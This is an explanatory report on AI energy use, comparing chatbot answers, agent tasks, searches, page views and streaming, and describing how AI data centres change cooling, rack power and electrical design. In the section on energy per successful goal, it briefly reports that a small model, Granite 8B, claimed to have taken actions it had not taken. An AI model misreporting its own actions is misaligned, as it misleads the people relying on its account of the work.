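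Hausfather (2026) did the same kind of count for eight weeks of unusually heavy use in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. The 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cache reads. Hausfather tried three published sets of energy factors and varied the energy use of a cached token between 1% and 25% of that of a new one. The central estimate was 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or 600 times Google's figure for a median chatbot prompt. The median session used about 600 Wh.

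| Estimate | Tokens | Energy | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, EcoLogits | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh | 10 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own method | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh | 250 Wh |

Hausfather's median session used about 15 times as much energy as Couch's because it processed about 17 times as many tokens. Their figures per token nearly agree, which was likely because both assume that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one. Couch's factors would put the engineer's ten weeks at about 67 kWh, between the two estimates from Vartziotis and colleagues. If rereading takes roughly as much energy as the memory traffic requires, several tens of kilowatt-hours is more believable than either 10 or 250.

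TokWatt, Bahi's database, lists 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent (range 60 to 290), 321 Wh for a session (41 to 1,200) and 2,150 Wh for a developer's day (1,200 to 5,900). These values add no new evidence, because the task value is Hausfather's estimate and the other two are midpoints between Hausfather's and Couch's. Bahi calls them the least certain values in the database.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes widely used energy statistics, assumes much lighter agent use than Hausfather's. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the IEA's method assumes four to six calls in a row and puts agentic and reasoning tasks at several to tens of watt-hours. Hausfather's prompts averaged 12 calls, each with a very long context. The IEA wrote in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that video, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds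 or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, a range wide enough to include both light and heavy agent use.

### Energy per successful goal

All these figures count the energy of a task whether or not the agent got it right. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, propose dividing by successes instead:

energy per successful goal = energy of all attempts ÷ goals achieved

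The energy per success equals the average energy per goal divided by the success rate. Suppose two models each try to fix the same 100 bugs. The smaller one uses 100 Wh per bug and fixes 40, so each fix takes 10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 Wh. The larger one uses 150 Wh per bug and fixes 90, so each fix takes 15,000 ÷ 90 = 167 Wh. The smaller model uses a third less energy per bug attempted but 50% more per fix. The larger model uses less energy per fix as long as it fixes more than 60 bugs, which is 1.5 times as many as the smaller one.

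Panigrahy and colleagues found such reversals in 6 of 14 rankings of small open models. In a test that required several tool calls, IBM's Granite 8B used 1,860 joules per goal and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B used 2,223. Granite completed every run without achieving any of the goals. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, it had written its tool calls as ordinary text or reported actions it hadn't taken. Gpt-oss succeeded 78% of the time, so it used 2,834 joules per success.

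Retries also use a lot of energy. When the researchers forced an attempt at a reasoning problem to fail, it used about as much energy as a successful one. Energy per model call hardly changed, so an operator tracking only that figure would have missed the extra energy use.

The same measure can show whether a job needs an agent. In all 41 comparisons where a single model call already succeeded fairly often, the agent used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per success. The agent did better on an exact calculation that the models usually got wrong in text, because it passed the numbers to a calculator. An agent that uses ten times as much energy per attempted goal can use less energy per success only if the single call fails more than 90% of the time. The agents in these tests never checked their own answers, and one that runs tests on its code might succeed more often.

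Adding more agents seems to help even less. Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, compared designs on five software tasks and found that teams of agents used on average 6.4 times as much energy as a single query. Of the 66 set-ups that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy, speed and energy, only one was a multi-agent team. A single query could at least attempt these tasks, such as spotting a security flaw in a piece of code. Fixing a bug in a large project usually requires searching files and running tests, so the practical choice there is between one agent and another.

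## Energy figures for web pages, search and video, and how AI answers compare

Whether 0.3 Wh is a lot for a chatbot answer depends partly on how much energy people's other online activities use. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes enough data to calculate the energy of a Wikipedia page view, and streaming companies have measured their video servers. The evidence on web search is much weaker, and most comparisons between AI and search go back to a Google blog post from January 2009.

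### A page view on Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Sustainability* page reports that its data centres used 14.37 kWh per million page views in 2023, or 0.014 Wh (52 joules) per view. The figure, which covers Wikipedia and its sister projects, rose by 28% between 2020 and 2023.

Wikimedia's real figure is some 700 times the roughly 0.07 joules that the earlier benchmark calculation gave for a page of 100 small files. Wikimedia's figure divides all the data-centre electricity by page views, so each view includes a share of the electricity used for editing, image storage, backup machines and idle capacity. Bots also add to the electricity use. According to Pew Research Center, crawlers, AI bots and other programs viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025. It is unclear from Wikimedia's table whether such visits count as page views. If they don't, the energy per human view includes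 the electricity used to serve bots.

Chatbots seem to run much closer to their best-case energy use than web servers do. The worked example for a 70-billion-parameter model gave 0.064 Wh at best, and Google measured 0.24 Wh for a different model of its own, about four times as much. Companies have a strong reason to keep expensive accelerators busy, while an idle web server costs little. An AI answer therefore takes only about 17 times as much energy as a web page by the two operators' own figures, compared with 3,400 times by the benchmark figures.

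These are averages, and the marginal energy of one more page view is probably far below 52 joules.

### An hour of video

Most of the electricity for streaming goes to equipment in the viewer's home. Carbon Trust's *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021), which received seed funding from Netflix, estimates that an hour of streaming in Europe used 188 Wh in 2020. Screens accounted for 86 Wh of that. Data centres used about 1 Wh, a figure based on streaming companies' own measurements.

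The report attributes 71 Wh of home router electricity to an hour of video, although it also assumes that a router draws 10 watts, which is only 10 Wh in an hour. The figure is so high because the usual method divides a router's electricity by the gigabytes that pass through it. Video uses a lot of gigabytes, so the method assigns one hour of viewing about seven hours of the router's electricity, including electricity used while the router was idle.

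The report also describes a newer method, the power model, which Jens Malmodin of the network equipment company Ericsson proposed in 2020. It divides the constant power of a line among the devices using it and adds a little for the data:

network power = 3 × 6.5 W ÷ active devices + 0.057 W × megabits per second

Each fixed line accounts for 6.5 watts in the network whether or not anyone is using it, and the factor of three allocates the energy used while the line is idle. The router's 10 watts are allocated the same way, with nothing added for data.

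In this model, switching from standard definition to 4K multiplies the data by seven but raises the network's emissions by only 26%, and those of the whole chain by 1%. The 26% implies about seven active devices per line. With that number, the two methods compare as follows for an hour of average viewing:

| Part | Network and router shared by gigabyte | Network and router shared by the power model |
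|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 1 Wh | 1 Wh |
| Network | 20 Wh | 3 Wh |
| Home router | 71 Wh | 4 Wh |
| Set-top boxes and consoles | 10 Wh | 10 Wh |
| Screen | 86 Wh | 86 Wh |
| Total | 188 Wh | 104 Wh |

The Carbon Trust used the power model only to study changes in picture quality, because it was still unclear whether the model accounts for all the electricity networks use. The 104 Wh figure is therefore less certain than it appears.

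The IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) estimates that an hour of Netflix used 77 Wh in 2019, with about 55 Wh for devices, 18 Wh for data transmission and 4 Wh for data centres. The data-centre figure is probably a little high because it was calculated by dividing Netflix's reported electricity use, which includes offices and studios, by its viewing hours. The IEA first estimated emissions at 82 grams of carbon dioxide per hour. It cut this to 36 grams ten months later, after updating its data and calculating network energy per hour instead of per gigabyte.

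Some well-known figures were far higher. The Shift Project, a French think tank, published numbers that implied 6.1 kWh per hour of video, partly because it had mistaken megabits for megabytes. Its corrected figure was about 0.8 kWh, still ten times the IEA's. A television programme's claim about a music video implied 1.66 kWh per hour. The IEA pointed out that at this rate YouTube alone would use more electricity than all the world's data centres and data networks combined.

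Fraunhofer FOKUS (2024), a German research institute, also found that devices in the home dominate, with about 70–80% of the energy.

### Why website calculators mislead

Website owners can enter a page's address into an online calculator to estimate its emissions. These calculators usually use the Sustainable Web Design Model, which multiplies the page's size by a fixed amount of energy per gigabyte. *Updating Website Carbon to V4 of the Sustainable Web Design Model*, by the calculator maker Wholegrain Digital, describes the core of the method as dividing the total energy used by the internet by the total data transferred. Imperial College London's *Calculating emissions FAQs* lists the current factors as 0.055 kWh per gigabyte for data centres, 0.059 for networks and 0.080 for users' devices.

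The data-centre factor is easy to check, because operators' figures exist for three very different services:

| Service | Data sent | Data-centre energy by the calculator's factor | Data-centre energy from operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of video | 2.88 GB | 158 Wh | 1–4 Wh |
| Wikipedia page, if it is 1 MB | 0.001 GB | 0.055 Wh | 0.014 Wh |
| Short AI answer | about 2 kB | 0.0001 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

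The factor is at least 40 times too high for video and about 2,000 times too low for the AI answer. One average can't describe both because generating text takes far more work per gigabyte than sending a finished file.

Network energy use does not rise in proportion to data traffic. Wired network equipment must always be ready for incoming signals, so it draws nearly the same power at four in the morning as during the evening peak. Ericsson's *ICT energy evolution* reports that data traffic grew about 80-fold between 2007 and 2023, while the electricity used by information and communications technology grew only 1.4-fold. *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume* (Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin, 2024) concludes that energy per gigabyte is not enough to accurately estimate how much energy real networks use.

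If a site owner shrinks a page from four megabytes to two, the calculator halves its estimate, but the routers between the server and the reader draw almost the same power. Updates to the model can also change the estimate for the same page. Version 4 cut the results for some pages by up to two thirds because its newer data showed that internet traffic had doubled and total energy use had fallen.

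Data volume still matters because operators build networks for the busiest hour, so growing peak traffic eventually leads them to install more equipment. *Causal allocation of fixed impacts in product systems* (Schien, Shabajee and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns the network's constant energy use to the traffic that contributes to the peaks. By that logic, a film streamed in the evening is assigned more energy than a software update downloaded at night, even if both involve the same number of gigabytes.

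Energy use also rises more with traffic in mobile networks than in wired ones, as Manner noted in slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In Carbon Trust's model of a 4G network, the highest data setting involves 18 times as much data as the lowest and uses about 6.5 times as much energy for transmission.

Average electricity use per gigabyte can be suitable for dividing a network's annual electricity among its customers, and Carbon Trust defends it for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how much a change will save. Sustainable Web Design's *Estimating digital emissions* acknowledges the debate but keeps data transfer as the main input. Other tools, such as the Danish government's *Digst* and DIMPACT, from a group of media companies, use time instead. They multiply the power of the user's device by the length of use and add a share for data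 centres and networks, according to *Evaluating End-User Device Energy Models in Sustainability Reporting of Browser-Based Web Services* (2025).

### The search figure and the ten-times claim

In early 2009, news reports claimed that a typical Google search caused 7 grams of carbon dioxide emissions and took half as much energy as boiling a kettle. Google (2009) replied in a blog post that the average search used 0.3 Wh and caused 0.2 grams of emissions. Google counted the energy used by the servers that handle the query and by work done beforehand, such as building the search index. It left out the user's computer and didn't say whether it included cooling or idle machines.

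According to the post, each server works on a query for a few thousandths of a second. A 250-watt server uses one joule in four thousandths of a second, so a query would need about a thousand servers to use a kilojoule, unless much of that energy goes to the index and other shared work. The post doesn't break down the energy between direct work on the query and shared work.

Google repeated the figure four months later in *Energy and the Internet* (2009). In both posts, Google also says that a personal computer uses more energy than Google does "in the time it takes to do a Google search". This is true if that time includes about ten seconds of typing and reading on a 100-watt computer. It can't be only the 0.2 seconds Google takes to respond, because the computer would then have to draw 5,000 watts.

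*Google Reveals Energy Consumption to Tout Green Efforts* (Boulton, 2011) reported Google's first detailed disclosure of its electricity use, which was over 2 billion kWh in 2010. That total also covered Gmail, YouTube and other services, so dividing it by the number of searches would not give the energy used per search.

People still use the 2009 figure to compare search with AI. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (Porat and Yom-Tov, November 2026) compares 0.3 Wh for a Google search with 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request, "approximately ten times more". The 2.9 Wh figure is de Vries's 2023 estimate, which assumed very long replies.

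De Vries's other estimate, 3 Wh, was Google's 0.3 Wh per search multiplied by ten, a factor based on a remark about cost. Using that estimate to show that an AI answer takes ten times as much energy as a search is therefore circular.

*What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Ritchie, 2025) notes that more recent figures for a short answer are about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the 3 Wh that Ritchie used in an earlier article. This is about the same as the 2009 figure for a search.

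But that ratio is no better, because it compares an AI answer from 2025 with a search from 2009. The IEA wrote in 2020 that the energy efficiency of computing had doubled every 2.7 years since 2000. If that pace had held until 2025, the computing for a 2009 search would now take about 0.005 Wh, and a short AI answer would use 50 to 70 times as much. Google's search engine surely does more work per query now than in 2009, but nobody outside the company knows how much more, so the true ratio for 2025 could be anywhere between about 1 and 70. That range includes ten, though the reasons people give for that figure don't support it.

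Researchers also disagree on how much energy a web search uses. In an earlier version of their paper, Oviedo and colleagues wrote that an efficient AI service handling a billion queries a day would use 0.9 gigawatt-hours, "similar to the energy footprint of web search at that scale". At Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search, a billion searches would use a third of that.

### Everything inside the data centre

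For every service, the table below counts the energy used in the operator's data centres and excludes the public network and the user's device. The AI figures come from the operators, simulations and metered runs described in the previous two sections.

| Piece of work | Energy | Compared with an average Wikipedia page | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static page of 100 small files | 0.00002–0.001 Wh | a tenth or less | Server benchmarks |
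| Average Wikipedia page | 0.014 Wh | 1 | Operator's total for 2023 |
| Dynamic page | 0.002–0.14 Wh | 0.2–10 times | Rough calculation |
| Web search | 0.3 Wh | 21 times | Google's statement from 2009 |
| Hour of video | 1–4 Wh | 70–280 times | Operators' totals for 2019–2020 |
| Short AI answer | 0.24–0.73 Wh | 17–50 times | Google's measurement and a simulated service |
| Reasoning answer | 2–8 Wh | 140–560 times | Laboratory tests and simulation |
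| Agent task | 25–150 Wh | 1,700–10,000 times | One metered agent and token logs |

The low end for a dynamic page assumes that the page keeps one processor core busy for a second. The high end assigns all of Wikimedia's electricity to the roughly 10% of requests that its caches can't answer, which is surely too much because the caching servers use electricity too. The static-page range and the low end for dynamic pages include only the server's energy use, not that of the rest of the building.

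The ratio between the energy used by a short AI answer and by a Wikipedia page is reasonably well supported, because each figure starts from an operator's own records. But Wikipedia is unusual in carrying no advertising. A commercial page that runs an auction for every advertisement probably takes more computing, which would make the ratio smaller. The comparison with video is also fairly well supported. An hour of streaming uses as much energy in the data centre as 1 to 17 short AI answers.

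The roughly tenfold difference in energy use between a reasoning answer and a short one is within the range found in laboratory tests. For agents, the table's range already spans a factor of six, and an agent running alone on its own server used 830 Wh. Only the search row uses a single figure, which is nearly 18 years old.

Comparisons between AI and video often count different equipment for each. An hour of streaming takes 77 to 188 Wh, as much as several hundred short AI answers, but the streaming figure includes the network and devices, while the figure for the answers leaves out the screen they are read on. Suppose someone spends an hour asking a chatbot 20 short questions on a laptop that draws 20 watts. The laptop uses 20 Wh and the data centre about 5 to 15 Wh. If they watch a film for that hour instead, the laptop again uses about 20 Wh but the data centre uses only 1 to 4 Wh, so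 the chatbot takes more energy than the film. Watching the film on a 100-watt television would take far more than either.

Malmodin (2023), in *Just measure it*, metered a Swedish household of four and found that the main television and the equipment attached to it used 304 kWh a year. That is enough electricity for about 900,000 short AI answers at 0.34 Wh each.

### Answers that replace searches, and answers that add to them

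A chatbot answer that settles a question may replace several searches and page views, but avoiding those page views saves little energy. At Wikimedia's average energy use per page view, a short AI answer must replace at least 17 page views to save any data-centre energy. If it also replaces a search, any net saving depends on whether that search uses 0.3 Wh or far less.

The user's own time matters more. A 20-watt laptop uses a third of a watt-hour in a minute, about as much as it takes to generate the answer. The times in this example are invented, but they show the effect:

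| | Search and four pages | AI answer only | AI answer, then the same search and pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the laptop | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Laptop | 1.7 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 2.0 Wh |
| Data centres | 0.4 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| Total | 2.0 Wh | 0.7 Wh | 2.7 Wh |

By this count, a short answer offsets its own energy use if it saves about a minute of laptop time, and a reasoning answer that uses 4 Wh does so if it saves 12 minutes. This holds only if the person then switches the laptop off, and most people will use it for something else instead.

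Some evidence suggests that AI answers replace page views. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and AI summaries in search results. Pew Research Center, which describes this report, also found that Google users are less likely to click on links when a summary appears. Neither result shows how many searches people skipped. The explanation for the 8% fall is Wikimedia's own, and page-view counts don't show what readers did instead.

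Other AI answers clearly add to existing energy use. A Google AI Overview appears after the user has already searched, so it can save visits to other sites but not the search itself, and some users would have been satisfied with the ordinary results. Chatbots also run searches and read pages before they answer, so some of the old traffic continues, but from bots instead of people. At Wikimedia's average energy per view, the 88 billion bot views of 2025 would use about 1.3 gigawatt-hours, as much as five billion short answers from Gemini. This estimate is crude because not all of those bots collect pages for AI companies, and bots often request pages that aren't in the caches.

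Whether AI reduces or increases energy use overall depends on how often each case occurs, and there are no good data on that. Search engines show AI summaries whether or not the user wants one, so much of the energy used for AI in search is probably additional.

### Language models inside search

A search engine can also use a language model to rank results without showing the user any generated text. The energy used then depends on how many documents the model processes, which makes "a search" harder to define.

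Porat and Yom-Tov measured this trade-off with Lucene, a widely used open-source keyword search program, and DeepSeek-V3. The most accurate method was to have DeepSeek score every candidate document, and 53% of its top ten results for long, detailed queries were relevant. By the earlier arithmetic for an H100 at full speed, DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 0.007 Wh to read a 500-token document. Scoring a hundred of them would therefore take at least 0.7 Wh, about twice as much as a short chatbot answer.

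The researchers then trained a small model to predict DeepSeek's scores from the words and meaning of each document. DeepSeek first scores a few documents, and the small model learns from those scores. In each round after that, DeepSeek scores the document where the small model's prediction differs most from the keyword ranking, and the small model learns from the new score. After a limited number of rounds, the small model ranks all the documents. This took 3.3% of the energy of the full method, and 46% of the top ten results were relevant.

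Both methods helped less with short queries, which make up most searches. Porat and Yom-Tov cite an analysis of about 15 million queries to Microsoft's MSN search engine, in which the average query had 2.4 words and 90% had fewer than five. A search engine that had a large model score the results of every query would use most of the energy on short queries, where it improves the results least. The test covered only 50 topics from a standard collection of documents, so the 3.3% may not apply to a commercial search engine.

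For some searches, a small language model can replace the index. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied queries like "nyt connections", where the user wants one particular page. They gave each of 201 million pages a two-token identifier and trained a four-billion-parameter model to write the right identifier for a query. The model put the right page first 59.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for a conventional system that matches queries to pages by meaning and at most 37.5% for large commercial models answering from memory.

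The large models cost at least 40 times as much per query, but this figure compares list prices with the cost of rented GPU time, and the paper doesn't report energy. An operation count gives some idea of energy use. The small model reads a query of at most 32 tokens and writes two, keeping 20 candidates as it does so, which means it processes about 50 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, it performs roughly 0.4 trillion operations, about 1/300 of the 126 trillion in the worked example of a chatbot answer. The model also runs on one GPU with 10 gigabytes of memory, while an exact search by meaning needs 412 gigabytes.

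It is less useful for other kinds of search. The conventional system did better on rarely visited pages, and a 2002 analysis found that only a fifth to a quarter of queries ask for a particular page.

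## How the inside of a data centre changes for AI

A rack of current AI accelerators draws at least 26 times as much power as an ordinary server rack and turns nearly all of it into heat in about the same floor space. Most halls built for web hosting can't supply that much power to a single rack or remove the heat, so operators have to change the wiring and cooling along with the computers.

### A conventional hosting hall

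A hosting hall contains rows of racks, cabinets about two metres tall with servers stacked inside. Electricity arrives from the grid as alternating current (AC), passes through transformers and a battery system that takes over during power cuts, and travels to the racks at around 400 volts. Each server's power supply converts it to low-voltage direct current (DC), because chips run on DC.

Cooling units blow cold air into the aisle in front of the racks. Fans inside the servers pull the air through, and it comes out the back perhaps 12 degrees warmer.

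Power demand in a conventional web-hosting hall is fairly steady. Thousands of servers handle small, unrelated requests, so some are busy while others are idle, and total demand rises and falls over hours as people wake up and go to bed.

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators in spring 2026 for the most common rack power at their site. The average answer was 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without the few sites that have very powerful racks. The most frequent answer was 4–5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade. At 76% of sites, no rack reaches 30 kW. The averages count a small company's server room and a giant AI site equally, so they describe the typical building but give little information about where most of the computing happens.

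### Why AI racks draw so much power

Large models don't fit on one chip. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight H100s. Chips that share a model need fast links between them. The fastest affordable links are copper, which carries such signals cleanly only over short distances, so NVIDIA puts 72 accelerators in one rack and connects them with links fast enough for them to work as a single computer.

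The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, traces the effect on rack power:

| NVIDIA system | Chips per rack | Power per chip | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2020) | 32 | 400 W | 13 kW |
| Blackwell | 72 | 1,000 W | 130 kW |
| Announced Rubin system | not given | not given | 600 kW |

The 13 kW in the first row looks too low. The IEA says it covers processors, networking and storage as well as the 32 chips, but at 400 watts each the chips alone use 12.8 kW. Servers of that generation drew up to 6.5 kW for eight chips, so four full servers would need 26 kW. On that basis, rack power grew about fivefold between Ampere and Blackwell. Chip power alone grew by a similar factor, from 12.8 to 72 kW. The popular tenfold figure seems to compare only the chips in the older rack with the whole of the newer one.

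The 600 kW system has not shipped. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it in March 2025 for release in the second half of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the rack, called Kyber, would be delayed to 2028 because the large circuit board that connects its chips was hard to make. NVIDIA replied, "Our roadmap is intact", without giving details (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026)).

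NVIDIA (2026) announced at the end of May that Vera Rubin NVL72, which keeps the older rack design and 72 accelerators, was in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives power figures of 145, 330 and 570 kW for three successive generations and links Vera Rubin to the second. The 330 kW figure may be the most the power equipment can supply, in which case the rack would draw less.

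### Why air is not enough

The heat that a flow of air or water can carry away depends on three things:

heat removed per second = volume per second × heat capacity × temperature rise

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4,200 kilojoules, or 3,500 times as much. The table assumes a rise of 12 degrees and a rack front of 1.2 square metres.

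| Rack power | Air needed | Average air speed at the rack front | Water needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW | 0.35 m³ per second | 1 km/h | 0.1 litres per second |
| 130 kW | 9 m³ per second | 27 km/h | 2.6 litres per second |
| 600 kW | 42 m³ per second | 125 km/h | 12 litres per second |

Cooling a 600 kW rack with air would require hurricane-speed airflow. Air cooling is impractical even at 130 kW, because servers block most of the rack's opening and the air has to move much faster through the gaps. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so pushing 26 times as much air through the same space takes thousands of times as much power. Air-cooled chips also need bulky metal fins, which would force apart chips that need to be close together.

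In direct liquid cooling, a metal block with fine channels, called a cold plate, sits on each chip. Coolant flows through the channels, picks up heat and runs to a distribution unit with pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a separate water loop, which carries it to coolers outside the building. The two loops never mix, so dirt from the building's pipes can't clog the fine channels. Google has announced that it will share its design for a distribution unit, according to Converge Digest's *Google Pushes 1 MW AI Rack Power Architecture and Liquid Cooling Blueprint*. The computing trays in NVIDIA's latest rack design have no fans.

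Liquid cooling can save energy as well as space. Cold plates work even with fairly warm coolant, so in many climates outside air can cool the liquid for much of the year without refrigeration. The IEA says liquid cooling also makes waste heat easier to reuse. One drawback is that a full AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to IEA figures, and an older floor may not hold it.

### Eight hundred volts

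Two formulas explain why AI racks need a higher voltage:

current = power ÷ voltage

power lost in a conductor = current² × resistance

In most current AI racks, units called power shelves convert the incoming AC to DC at 54 volts, and copper bars carry it to the computing trays. As racks become more powerful, the current grows very large:

| Rack power | Current at 54 volts | Current at 800 volts |
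|---|---|---|
| 130 kW | 2,400 amperes | 160 amperes |
| 600 kW | 11,100 amperes | 750 amperes |
| 1,000 kW | 18,500 amperes | 1,250 amperes |

At 800 volts the current is 15 times smaller than at 54 volts, so a copper bar of the same size loses about 220 times less power. According to NVIDIA, the 54-volt design reaches physical limits above about 200 kW. A one-megawatt rack with this design would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars, and its stack of power shelves would be 2.8 metres tall, leaving no room for computers.

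Higher voltage also reduces the copper needed in the cables that lead to the racks, though published estimates of the saving differ. The IEA writes that doubling the voltage from 400 to 800 allows a copper cable a quarter of the size. NVIDIA claims only 45% less copper for the change from 415 volts AC to 800 volts DC. Both can be right, because the saving depends on whether heat limits the cable's size. A cable with a quarter of the copper carrying half the current loses the same amount of power as before, but in much less metal, so it gets hotter. If heat sets the limit, half the current needs about half the copper, which is close to NVIDIA's figure and probably the better guide for a crowded building.

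Direct current (DC) also needs fewer conversions. As a hypothetical example, if each conversion passes on 98% of the electricity, about 90% arrives after five conversions and about 94% after three. NVIDIA claims a similar end-to-end improvement of up to 5%. That is worthwhile on a large electricity bill, though tiny compared with the savings from batching.

High-voltage direct current is riskier to switch off than alternating current, which drops to zero many times a second and so helps put out the spark, or arc, that forms when a switch opens. The draft standard that StorageReview describes therefore requires sensors that detect arcs and connectors that stay locked while current flows.

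Operators are only beginning to make the change. NVIDIA plans three stages, starting in 2026 with a cabinet that takes ordinary AC and supplies 800 volts to the racks beside it. Equipment for a whole row should follow in 2027. In 2029, a new kind of transformer is supposed to convert grid power for an entire hall in one step, but the IEA notes that large versions are not yet on the market.

Even the first stage is optional for buyers of Vera Rubin, according to the research firm TrendForce, as reported in TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026). NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* acknowledges that most of today's AI sites were designed for AC. Storage, network equipment and cooling can stay on AC.

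The Chinese energy company Envision says it has completed the first commercial installation of an integrated 800-volt DC system. The site is in Inner Mongolia, and testing began there in August 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*). Envision sells the system, and whether it is the first depends on what counts as integrated and commercial.

### Why the power demand swings

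When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work through each step together. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before any can start the next step. The chips draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they wait. Because they do this together, the whole hall's power demand rises and falls sharply. The IEA cites oscillations of tens of megawatts, around half of a site's rated capacity, in less than a second. These swings can damage equipment in the building and disturb the voltage on the local grid.

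The IEA blames both training and model use, but doesn't say how much of the recorded swing came from each. More specific accounts link the swings to training. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* refers to joint research with Microsoft and OpenAI on oscillations from synchronised training. Lockwood, who keeps detailed technical notes on AI hardware, examined a display model of the power cabinet for a Kyber rack. Lockwood thinks its five battery units serve less to bridge power cuts than to protect upstream equipment from the power swings caused by 144 GPUs switching on and off together during training.

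Inference also causes power swings, but mostly on a smaller scale. In the metered agent test described earlier, two GPUs went from about 800 watts while the model was running to about 150 while the agent used a tool. Chips that share one model also use more or less power together, for instance when they finish a long prompt and start to write. But separate groups of chips serve different users and don't have to wait for each other, so their variations largely cancel. If a site has 400 groups and each one's power varies independently by 20% around its average, the site's total varies by only about 1% (20% divided by the square root of 400).

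That calculation assumes that the groups are independent. A software fault that stops every server at once would cause a sudden drop in power demand, and a scheduler that starts a huge batch of overnight jobs might cause a sudden rise. The estimate also needs checking against power recordings from a large inference-only site, and the IEA doesn't provide any. Still, ordinary chatbot traffic isn't synchronised, and without synchronised work it is hard to explain a swing of half the site's capacity every few seconds.

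### Capacitors and batteries

Smoothing these swings takes a lot of power but little energy. Suppose a training hall's demand alternates between 100 and 50 megawatts every second. To keep the draw from the grid constant at 75 megawatts, storage has to supply 25 megawatts for one second and absorb 25 megawatts the next. The energy moved each second is 25 megajoules, or about 7 kWh, roughly a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds.

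This happens 43,200 times a day, and repeated charging and discharging wears out a battery, although shallow cycles do less harm than full ones. Capacitors store charge without a chemical reaction and can stand far more cycles, so they handle the shortest swings and batteries handle the longer ones. Batteries also keep the site running during a power cut. Running the same hall at full load for five minutes without the grid would take more than 8,000 kWh.

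Envision combines two kinds of battery, according to DataCentreNews UK. Lithium iron phosphate units provide backup for two hours or more, while sodium-ion units charge and discharge over minutes to smooth out changes in AI power demand. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

Software can also smooth the load, for example by giving chips pointless calculations while they wait. In the hypothetical hall, keeping demand at 100 megawatts all the time would raise electricity use by a third. An operator would be unlikely to do this for long if capacitors were available.

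### PUE in old and new buildings

New, large sites use much less energy for cooling and power conversion than older ones. Donnellan and colleagues report PUE figures self-reported by operators, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) recalculates the average to give larger sites more weight.

| Type of site | PUE |
|---|---|
| Average site, each counted equally | 1.52 |
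| Average of operators' largest sites | 1.45 |
| Average weighted by capacity | 1.36 |
| Efficient new sites | 1.3 or lower |
| Google, as used in its Gemini study | 1.09 |

The average site's PUE fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators made easy improvements such as separating hot and cold air, and it has changed slowly since. Of the respondents, 27% work in a building that is more than 15 years old. A PUE of 1.52 is probably too high for estimates of AI's energy use, since AI servers tend to be in newer and larger buildings.

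Moving the same servers from a building with a PUE of 1.52 to one with 1.09 would cut total energy by 28%, but AI sites use racks that draw much more power. A building with a PUE of 1.52 draws 76 kW to run ten conventional racks at 5 kW each. A building with a PUE of 1.2 draws 1,560 kW to run ten Blackwell racks at 130 kW each, about 20 times as much.

PUE can get worse even when energy use falls. Suppose a hall's air-cooled servers use 100 kWh, including 10 for their own fans, and the building uses another 20. The total is 120 kWh and the PUE is 1.20. If liquid cooling makes the fans unnecessary and the building still uses 20 kWh, the servers use 90 kWh and the total falls to 110, but the PUE rises to 1.22. Moving power conversion out of the rack has a similar effect, because losses that used to count as computing energy now count as overhead.

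PUE also doesn't measure water use. With evaporative cooling, a site in a hot, dry place can have an excellent PUE and still use a great deal of water.

### Which changes inference needs

Liquid cooling and dense racks are used for inference as well as training. A very large model needs many closely connected chips to answer questions quickly, and adding more chips to a rack leaves room for larger batches of requests. Once racks are dense enough, the case for 800-volt power is the same regardless of workload.

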